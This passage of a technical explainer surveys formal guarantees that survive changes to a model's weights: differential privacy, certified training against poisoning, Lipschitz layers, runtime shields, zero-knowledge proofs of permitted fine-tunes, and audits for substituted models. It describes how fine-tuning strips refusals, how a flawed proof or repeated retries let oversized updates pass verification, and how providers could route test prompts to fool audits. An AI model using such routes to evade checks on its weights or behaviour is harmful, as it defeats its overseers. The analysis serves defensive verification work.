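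Filtering can still help by leaving a model with less for retraining to build on. The mathematics rules out only a guarantee based on mutual information alone. A proof of tamper resistance would also have to bound how much progress each allowed attack can make, including attacks that first rewrite the model into its fastest form.

### What protection is still possible

Developers can still make misuse harder. A defence that multiplies the attacker's computation by five may stop people with little skill or money, and combining several defences can force an attacker to defeat each one. To judge how much harder a defence makes retraining, testers need to attack an undefended model in the same way, use many more training updates than the developer planned for, and measure general ability as well as harmfulness.

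Accidental damage is easier to manage because nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards. The filtered models stayed stable when trained on Wikipedia text, which is useful evidence for this case even if a determined attacker could do more damage. SpecDef could also prevent accidental damage, but only for a model that nobody needs to fine-tune.

Stronger protection would have to come from outside the training process. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues propose future research on hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running, and functional encryption, which lets someone compute permitted results from encrypted data without seeing the data. They haven't built or tested either for language models. Such protection would enforce restrictions on retraining by letting people run a model without being free to read or change its weights, but it would also remove much of the freedom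 to study and adapt the model that open release provides.

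## Which guarantees come from the training procedure or the architecture rather than from the weights?

Some guarantees depend on the training procedure, the design of the layers, or a separate program that checks the network's outputs, so they don't require the weights to stay near their original values. Several survive weight changes of any size, but the properties they cover are narrow.

### Differential privacy

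Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the result of training. It applies to procedures that use random numbers, so that the same data could lead to different models. Call the procedure M, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

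A small ε means nobody can tell much from the model about whether a given record was in the training data. δ is a small allowance for failure.

The best-known large example is VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) reports ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10 for records of 1,024 tokens. Suppose an attacker would guess a secret correctly 1% of the time from a model trained without the sequence that contains it. Since e² is about 7.4, the attacker can succeed at most about 7.4% of the time when the sequence is included.

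The training method computes a separate gradient for each sequence, scales down any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to their sum before updating the weights. VaultGemma's training repeated this 100,000 times, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. Large batches help because they make the noise small compared with the part of the gradients that the sequences share.

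### Why later changes cannot weaken it

Let g be any later change to the model that doesn't use the private data, such as rounding the weights. For a set S of possible results, let T be the set of all models that g turns into members of S. The changed model is in S exactly when the original is in T, so

Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

The changed model therefore has the same ε and δ. If g is random, we can treat it as a fixed function drawn at random. The inequality holds for each such function, so it also holds on average. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) give this proof for δ = 0 in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*. *Formalization of Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) states the general result in the proof assistant Isabelle.

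This result, called post-processing, covers quantization, pruning, fine-tuning on other data and any combination of them. It holds however much they change the weights. It also covers an attacker who retrains the model with unlimited computing power, because the retraining is another choice of g.

The proof requires only that g not use the private data, but engineers can break this condition by accident. They do so if they take the calibration text for AWQ or GPTQ from that data, or if they make several pruned versions and pick the one that does best on it.

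The guarantee doesn't extend to new data either. If a hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma on patients' letters in the ordinary way, Google's data stays protected but the letters get no protection. Private fine-tuning also can't erase what a model has already memorised in ordinary pretraining, as Sinha and colleagues point out.

### How the privacy loss adds up

If a developer uses the private data again, the privacy losses add up. *The Role of Interactivity in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) states the rule for the relevant case, where the second computation may start from the first one's output. If the two steps are (ε₁, δ₁)-private and (ε₂, δ₂)-private, together they are (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-private.

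If a developer trains VaultGemma further on the same sequences, again privately and with ε = 2, the total ε becomes 4. Since e⁴ is about 55, the attacker's 1% chance of success could rise to 55%. A third such run would bring the total to 6 and the factor to about 403, so the bound would no longer rule out certain success. A single run without noise would remove the guarantee.

*Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) mentions a rule that gives a tighter bound than plain addition when there are many small privacy losses. For 100 uses with ε = 0.1 each, plain addition gives a total ε of 10, while the tighter rule gives about 6.3 if δ may increase by 10⁻⁶.

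The same arithmetic applies to text that appears in several records. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Seven copies have a combined ε of 14, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million. The formal guarantee for such a document still holds after every later change to the model, but it provides almost no protection.

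In practice the model seems to reveal much less than the bound allows. Sinha and colleagues gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no matches, even approximate ones, while every earlier Gemma model they tested produced some. Later fine-tuning could change this measured result without affecting the theorem.

### What privacy does not say about conduct

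Differential privacy limits how much a model's behaviour depends on any one training record, not what the model does. A training procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same harmful model is perfectly private (ε = 0).

Private training can also make a model less accurate. VaultGemma correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that privately trained models also state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles from their titles. An automatic checker compared its claims with the real articles. On AI topics, the real articles supported 37.7% of claims after ordinary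 training, 33.8% after private training with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8.

The original GPT-J scored 32.9%, and a copy trained in the ordinary way on other articles scored 30.3%. The private models scored close to these models that had never seen the articles, probably because they had learned fewer of the new facts. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a privately trained model learns a fact only if it recurs several times. The figures therefore don't show that privacy makes a model less honest, but users still get confident errors even though the privacy guarantee holds.

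### Bounding every model that training could produce

Certified training procedures also limit the influence of training data, but without adding noise. They bound how far the final weights could move if someone altered a limited number of records. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, Abstract Gradient Training.

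The program keeps an interval for each weight, initially containing only the starting value. For each batch, it bounds every example's gradient over all the weights in the intervals. It then assumes that an attacker alters the n examples in the batch that would do the most damage, and moves both ends of each interval accordingly. At the end, the intervals contain every model that training on the altered data could have produced. A verifier can then check a property over this whole box of weights. This method doesn't restrict training, unlike the certified regions described earlier, where a developer finds a safe box and forces training to stay inside it.

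A model with one weight illustrates both the method and its main weakness. The weight w starts at 0 and is trained to match the average of ten labels, six of them 1 and four of them 0. The gradient is w minus the average, and the learning rate is 0.5. An attacker may change one label, so the average can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. After one step, w lies between 0.25 and 0.35. After two steps, the true range is 0.375 to 0.525, but the method gives 0.325 to 0.575. The computed range is too wide because the method uses one end of the interval for the old weight and the other end for the same weight inside the gradient. After ten steps, the true range is 0.2 wide, while the computed interval is 11.3 wide, too wide to be useful.

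This is why the method works best with large batches and few passes through the data. The networks that Sosnin and colleagues certified were small, or they trained only part of a larger one:

- For predicting household electricity use, a typical network had one hidden layer of 50 neurons.
- For retinal scans, they fine-tuned only the final dense layer of a small convolutional network. Half of each batch of 6,000 images showed a disease that was new to the network. About 600 of these images had to be mislabelled before the guaranteed accuracy fell to the accuracy the network had before fine-tuning.
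- For steering a car from camera images, they fine-tuned only the dense layers, with 100, 50 and 10 neurons.

The calculation usually makes training take less than twice as long. A competing method trains 3,000 separate models on different parts of the data and takes a vote, so each altered record can affect only one model. On handwritten digits, this method gave stronger guarantees in every test but took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds.

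Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, measured how loose the intervals are. They trained a ten-weight classifier on 128 points, any one of which could have the wrong label. Their fast method took two seconds and produced ten intervals whose widths totalled 339.7. An exact solver took 54 minutes and found a total of 15.3, so the fast method overestimated the attacker's influence 22-fold.

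So far, exact answers are possible only for tiny problems. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) formulates the attack, the whole training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. The models had a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training points. On a set of 100 points, the solver found the provably worst attack within an hour for up to five changed labels. With more changes, it still gave a valid bound. The interval methods could not guarantee any accuracy on these datasets.

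All of these results assume fixed starting weights and a fixed data order, so a new random seed requires a new calculation. They also don't cover changes to the weights after the training run ends. If an engineer rounds the weights to a grid of step q, widening each interval by q/2 on both sides restores the guarantee, as long as the property still holds throughout the widened intervals. To cover later fine-tuning, the same interval calculation must continue through every step.

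The method is well suited to one planned change, retraining after people ask a company to delete their data. Sosnin and colleagues suggest bounding every model that training could produce with up to n records removed. If every model within these bounds gives the same prediction for a query, retraining wouldn't change it, so the company could keep using the current model for that query until it has received n requests.

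### Layers with a built-in limit on sensitivity

The Lipschitz certifiers described earlier must compute a new constant for every trained network. In some network designs, training cannot raise this constant above a chosen limit. Brau and colleagues review ways to build such networks. The most useful method for lasting guarantees trains a set of free parameters and uses a formula to convert them into weights. The formula always produces a matrix that never increases a vector's length.

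One such formula is the Cayley transform. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, it turns a single free parameter a into the matrix

[(1 − a²), −2a; 2a, (1 − a²)] / (1 + a²),

where the semicolon separates the rows. With a = 0.5 the rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). If retraining moves a to 3, they become (−0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). Both matrices are rotations, which leave the length of every vector unchanged, and so is the matrix for any other value of a. ReLU doesn't increase distances either, so a network made of these layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 however long anyone trains it.

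The other two approaches that Brau and colleagues describe are less durable. One adds a penalty to the training loss, which brings the matrices close to the limit but doesn't enforce it. The other uses a special optimizer that keeps the weights in the set of allowed matrices, but a single ordinary gradient step can take them out of it. Someone who fine-tunes such a model with standard software would lose the guarantee, probably without noticing.

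When L limits the whole list of scores, the margin can change by up to L√2 per unit of input change, so the certified radius is

margin / (L√2).

With L = 1, a margin of 0.34 certifies a radius of about 0.24. Retraining leaves L unchanged but may shrink the margin. If the margin fell to 0.034, the radius would shrink to 0.024. The network could also start giving wrong answers with large margins. The old certificates are therefore lost after retraining, but computing a new one still takes only one run of the network. To keep the new certificates useful, the developer has to continue training with a loss that rewards large margins.

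Rounding and pruning can break the limit. Engineers usually compute the matrix once after training and store it. If they round its entries of 0.6 and 0.8 to the nearest multiple of 0.5, they get 0.5 and 1, and the matrix stretches every vector by a factor of 1.118. Ten such layers could stretch a difference threefold, so certified radii that still assume L = 1 would be three times too large. Pruning one of the two 0.6 entries from the original matrix raises its stretching factor from 1 to about 1.15. Adding a LoRA update to the stored matrix can also break the limit. Computing a new upper bound on each changed matrix's stretching factor and using it in the formula fixes this, provided the certifier also accounts for floating-point errors.

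These guarantees are mostly unavailable for language models. The attention layers in transformers multiply the input by itself, so their sensitivity to input changes has no upper limit. Researchers have designed replacement layers whose sensitivity is limited, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Checking actions outside the network

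A runtime shield is a separate program that examines each action a network proposes and replaces it if it would break a formal rule. The guarantee then takes the form

*for all weights θ and all inputs x, the action that is carried out obeys the rule.*

The proof covers only the shield. In the Frozen Lake grid world, where SafeAdapt certified a box of weights, a shield could block the moves on the same list of dangerous moves. The shield would work equally well for a network with random weights.

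The shield's rule has to check far enough ahead. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If a wall is 45 metres away and the network outputs a command to hold this speed for another half-second, the car would travel 10 metres without hitting anything, so a shield that checks only that half-second would allow it. But the car would then be 35 metres from the wall and unable to stop in time. A correct shield allows an action only if the car could still stop in time afterwards, and otherwise brakes. If the car can stop in time at the start, it still can after every step, so by induction it never hits the wall.

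This argument holds only if the brakes, the road and the distance sensor match the assumptions built into the shield. If another neural network measures the distance, replacing that network can void the guarantee even though the shield is unchanged. A shield also doesn't ensure that the controller is useful. After bad retraining, the car might brake constantly and never reach its destination.

With language models, a shield can enforce rules that a program can check exactly. It can stop an agent from writing files outside one folder, or reject payments above a fixed amount. It can't decide whether an answer is harmful, because "harmful" has no precise definition. Developers often use a second neural network to filter harmful answers, but its error rate is known only from testing and can change when somebody retrains it. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the shield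 or any other outside filter.

### How the four guarantees compare

| Guarantee | What must stay fixed | What may vary | What it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | The noisy training procedure, and no further use of the private data | Everything done to the model afterwards | How much the model reveals about one training record |
| Certified training | Starting weights, data order and training settings | A limited number of training records | Properties a verifier can bound over a box of weights, such as a minimum accuracy |
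| Lipschitz layers | The layer design and the formula that produces the weights | All the free parameters | How fast the scores can change with the input |
| Runtime shield | The checking program and the facts it assumes | The entire network | Rules about actions that a program can decide |

Of the four approaches, certified training can guarantee the widest range of properties of the network's own behaviour, but it allows the least change to the network and works only at small scale. Differential privacy is the only one that developers have both applied to the whole training of a billion-weight language model and shown to give a guarantee that survives unrestricted retraining by outsiders. None of the four can guarantee that a language model keeps refusing harmful requests.

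These guarantees also differ in what a user has to take on trust. An expert can check a shield by reading its code, or a layer by recalculating how far it stretches its inputs. But the expert can't tell from the finished weights whether the developer added the noise or which records were used in training, so differential privacy and certified training need separate evidence that the developer followed the procedure.

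## How can anyone check that a changed model came from an approved one by a permitted change?

A developer who keeps an update inside a certified region, or adds the noise that differential privacy requires, knows that the guarantee holds. Customers and regulators often have to trust the developer about this, because the weights and training data are trade secrets. Cryptography can replace some of that trust by tying a certificate to exact weights and proving facts about weights without revealing them.

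### Tying a certificate to exact weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. Whoever issues a certificate can publish it with the digest of the weights it covers, and anyone with a copy of the weights can hash the copy and check whether the digests match.

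Any edit to a model's file changes its digest, so it no longer matches the approved one. This happens when the two-weight classifier is rounded from 0.26 and −0.24 to 0.25 and −0.25, which voids its certificate. It also happens when the classifier is retrained to 0.27 and −0.23, which improves the worst margin, or when the same numbers are saved in another file format. A mismatch shows that the file is different, but not by how much or whether the difference matters.

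Comparing digests also requires a copy of the weights. A commitment lets a developer commit publicly to specific weights without revealing them. In the simplest version, the developer hashes the weights together with a long secret random number and publishes the result. The commitment is binding, meaning the developer can't later pass off other weights as the committed ones, and hiding, meaning the published string reveals nothing useful about the weights. Without the random number, anyone could hash a list of well-known models and look for a match.

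A zero-knowledge proof then convinces a checker that some statement about the committed weights is true, without revealing anything else about them.

### Proving how a model was trained

The most ambitious claim to prove is that the committed weights came from running a stated algorithm on committed data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that this is much harder than proving that a model produced a single answer, because training is long, often involves randomness, and each step depends on the last. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) says that until very recently researchers considered such proofs impractical for large networks, and that most early work covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. It adds that these proofs can hide the data but not the training procedure, which many companies want to keep secret.

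*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects reported times for proofs of training. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. Training VaultGemma, the privately trained language model, took 100,000 steps. Proving that many steps at Kaizen's speed would take 2.8 years even for the classifier, which is about 100 times smaller than VaultGemma. Another system proves that training met a stated level of differential privacy, which is what an outsider would want to know about VaultGemma. It took 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights.

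Because such a proof takes so much computation, it helps to reuse it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a design called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the data and the weights and proves once that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the data or the weights, along with a proof that the developer did it correctly.

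Liang and colleagues have the developer prove a finished model's test score instead of how the model was trained. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tailor the model to the test. The developer then proves what score the committed model gets on those texts. They report that making a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and that checking it takes under half a second. These times are sums of separate benchmarks of the model's operations, run on synthetic numbers, so they don't include everything a complete proof would need.

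Despite its name, the method therefore gives no evidence of where a model came from. It ties a test result to particular weights, so an update needs a new commitment and a new test. It proves the score only for a copy whose weights are rounded to integers, and that copy may behave differently from the floating-point model that customers use.

### Proving what kind of change was made

Between a digest, which shows only whether anything changed, and a full proof of training lies a more modest statement, that the new weights differ from the approved ones only in a permitted way. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, give zero-knowledge proofs for three kinds of change:

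- **Small.** The size of an update is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The checker picks 40 random lists of plus and minus signs. For each list, the developer gives every weight change its sign, adds them all up, and proves that the total, called a projection, is below a threshold.
- **Low-rank.** A rank-8 update is a sum of eight products of a column and a row. The developer commits to the columns and rows, written as polynomials, and the checker compares the two sides at a random point. If the update has a higher rank, the chance that they agree is below 2^−243.
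- **Sparse.** The developer commits to a list of at most k changed weights. A random weighted sum over the whole model almost certainly exposes a change that isn't on the list.

They tried all three on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it with LoRA at rank 8. The policy allowed rank-8 changes to the 48 attention matrices, changes to each feed-forward matrix of size up to 3.0, and changes to at most 200 entries of the token embedding. The combined proof was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the raw weight changes. Making it took 6.2 minutes on one processor core, and checking it took 10.5 milliseconds. When the policy allowed only rank 4, the checker rejected every attention matrix.

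These figures come from a prototype that simulates the polynomial commitments, so real cryptography would probably change them. Some also look like estimates rather than measurements. The embedding has about 38.6 million entries, but its proof reportedly took 12.4 seconds, exactly the time reported for a synthetic block one-ninth the size.

The low-rank proof also has a practical problem, because rounding usually raises the rank of a low-rank matrix. Multiplying the column (0.4, 0.7) by the row (0.4, 0.7) gives a rank-1 matrix with rows (0.16, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.49). Rounded to one decimal place, the rows are (0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5), and the rank is 2. In a large matrix, rounding can raise the rank from 8 to the maximum. An honest developer who merges an adapter into the weights and saves them at ordinary precision could therefore fail an exact rank test. The proof works if the developer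 keeps the adapter separate or stores enough digits to hold the product exactly.

If each proof compares a model only with its predecessor, a series of permitted updates can take the model well outside the policy even though every proof is valid. Ten rank-8 updates in a row can add up to a rank-80 change, and ten updates of size ε can move the weights by 10ε. To prevent this, each proof has to compare the model with the approved original, or the policy has to limit the total change.

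### An error in the small-update theorem

Shang and colleagues state that an update that passes the small-update test is almost certainly not much larger than the permitted size ε. With 40 projections and a permitted error rate of 0.5%, each projection's threshold is 4.4ε, and the theorem bounds the update's size at 1.35ε.

The theorem is false. Suppose a developer changes only one weight, by 4ε. Each projection is then 4ε or −4ε, whatever the signs, so all 40 are below the threshold and the update always passes. More projections wouldn't help, since they would all have the same size. In the GPT-2 test, where ε was 3.0, a developer could have changed one feed-forward weight by 13, and the proof would have been valid.

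The mistake is in the appendix. The proof uses a correct formula for limiting how often a projection is *large* to limit how often it is *small*, which doesn't follow.

A weaker version of the theorem can be proved. For an update of size s, the average squared projection is s², and the average fourth power is at most 3s⁴. A standard inequality then shows that a squared projection exceeds θs² with a probability of at least

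(1 − θ)² / 3

for any θ between 0 and 1. With θ = 0.39 this is about 12.4%, so the chance that all 40 projections stay below that level is about 0.876^40, or 0.5%. An update that passes is therefore at most 4.4ε / √0.39, or about 7ε, except with that probability.

Even a 0.5% chance of passing is too high for the non-interactive version, in which a hash of the developer's own messages determines the random signs. A developer whose update fails can make a trivial edit, get new signs and try again, and would succeed after about 200 attempts on average. Using several hundred projections instead of 40 would make success practically impossible, but the proof would be proportionally longer.

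One of the experiments is also hard to reconcile with the stated threshold of 4.4ε. Shang and colleagues report that the test rejected 498 of 500 updates of size 1.5ε that were spread evenly over the weights. The projections of such an update behave like normal random numbers with a standard deviation of 1.5ε, so at least one of the 40 projections should exceed the threshold, and cause a rejection, only about 13% of the time. The program may have used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

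The error doesn't affect the low-rank and sparse proofs. General-purpose methods can prove the size of a change exactly. In the paper's comparison, such a proof is only 192 bytes, but producing it takes about 11 hours for a matrix with 16.8 million entries, compared with 19 seconds for the random projections.

### Weights are not behaviour

The main limit, which Shang and colleagues acknowledge, is that their proofs restrict how the weights change, not how the model behaves. A low-rank update can change every entry of a matrix by any amount, and harmful fine-tuning often uses LoRA. Guo and colleagues found that even LoRA training on harmless, ordinary instructions weakened a Llama model's refusals, and those updates could have come with valid low-rank proofs.

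A certified weight region could supply the missing link. Suppose a verifier has proved a property for every weight setting in a region T around the approved weights θ. Suppose also that a sound proof shows that the new weights θ′ satisfy

‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ρ,

where the bars stand for the size of the update. If every weight setting within ρ of θ lies in T, then θ′ lies in T, and the new model has the property. The checker never has to see θ′ or verify the network again. This conclusion is an inference from the two kinds of result, and it still needs experiments to show whether it would be useful.

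For the two-weight classifier, an update of size ρ can lower the worst margin by at most √(0.97² + 1.03²)·ρ, or about 1.415ρ. That margin is 0.005, so every update smaller than 0.0035 is safe. To guarantee safety with the repaired theorem, which allows for a factor of 7, the checker would have to set ε to 0.0005.

The regions that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify in their experiments are boxes, which limit each weight separately. A limit ρ on the total size of an update allows the whole change to fall on one weight, so ρ can't exceed the distance to the nearest side of the box. For example, a GPT-2 feed-forward matrix has about 2.36 million entries. If a box lets each entry move by 0.001, it contains updates of size up to 1.536, but the largest permitted ρ is 0.001. In large networks, the size proof would therefore exclude nearly all the updates that the box allows.

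A better match would be a zero-knowledge proof that every weight lies between its two limits. This requires a check for each weight, so it would probably take much longer than 40 projections. Another option is to certify a region defined by total size from the start, as in the two-weight example.

### Is the provider running the approved model?

All of these proofs are about committed weights. Someone who uses a model over the internet sees only its answers, and the provider could commit to one model and serve another. A zero-knowledge proof for each answer would prevent this, but few services offer one, so researchers have developed statistical tests.

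Ordinary benchmarks are a weak way to detect a substituted model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized substitutes can score close enough to the original to be hard to distinguish, especially when an auditor can run the benchmark only a few times. A slightly lower score could also come from an undisclosed sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the auditor instead collects answers from a trusted copy and from the provider, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model. Its own test can detect when a provider replaces Gemma-2-9b-it with a 4-bit copy.

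Substitution appears to be common at least among unofficial resellers that claim to provide access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Of 24 model endpoints from three of the services, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash was 83.82% accurate through Google and about 37% accurate through the resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that passing the identification test supports a model's identity but doesn't prove it, and that a service that passes could switch models later.

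Honest providers complicate the tests because they choose different temperatures, hidden instructions and repetition penalties. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a test that allows for these differences. The auditor needs a copy of the named model to measure how surprising each of the provider's answers is. If the model's own answers to a prompt would have an average surprise of 50 with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a surprise of 70 scores 4, because it is four standard deviations above the average. The test uses the single temperature that brings the average score closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the provider if there are more of these answers than honest settings would explain.

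With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider answered 10% of requests with another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older methods, adapted to allow for the same range of honest settings, detected nothing in the settings where the company tried them.

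The remaining three settings all involved an earlier version of the named model. When Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform replaced 10% of the longer answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the test never detected the substitution. When it replaced 25%, the test detected it only 7% of the time. A fine-tuned copy of an approved model may resemble that model even more closely than an earlier version does. The test also treats 8-bit versions as acceptable, so it isn't designed to detect the rounding that can void a certificate.

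### How regulators treat change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the rule that most resembles a persistent guarantee. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of a medical device that uses AI can ask for approval of future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assesses their impact. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each.

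A plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as the device still detects at least 90% of tumours in a fixed test set. The planned modifications are the class of changes, the acceptance criteria express the property, and the validation procedure is meant to keep each update within the plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, explains that a change outside the plan, or one that fails its criteria, needs a new submission. Unlike a certified region, the plan doesn't establish in advance that every permitted update is safe, so the maker has to test each one and measure its performance.

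This approach is harder to apply to devices built on language models. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists parts of such a device that could change, including the underlying model, prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails. Some of these can change while the weights stay the same, and a device maker that rents its model may not control the weights. The rules for these devices are still unsettled in late 2026. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* reports that the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include draft guidance on generative AI and a final version of its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life.

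Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its duties then cover only the modification, and are mainly to document the changes and the new training data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, adds that later changes by the original provider never create a new model. That provider must still keep its documentation up to date, and providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

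The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Computation is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations, so even for the smallest such models the limit is about a third of that, or 3.3 × 10^22. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on a million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^16 operations, less than two millionths of the limit. Ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and simple rounding involves no training. A company can therefore stay far below the limit and still invalidate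 the original provider's safety tests, although the limit makes sense as a way to spare small developers paperwork.
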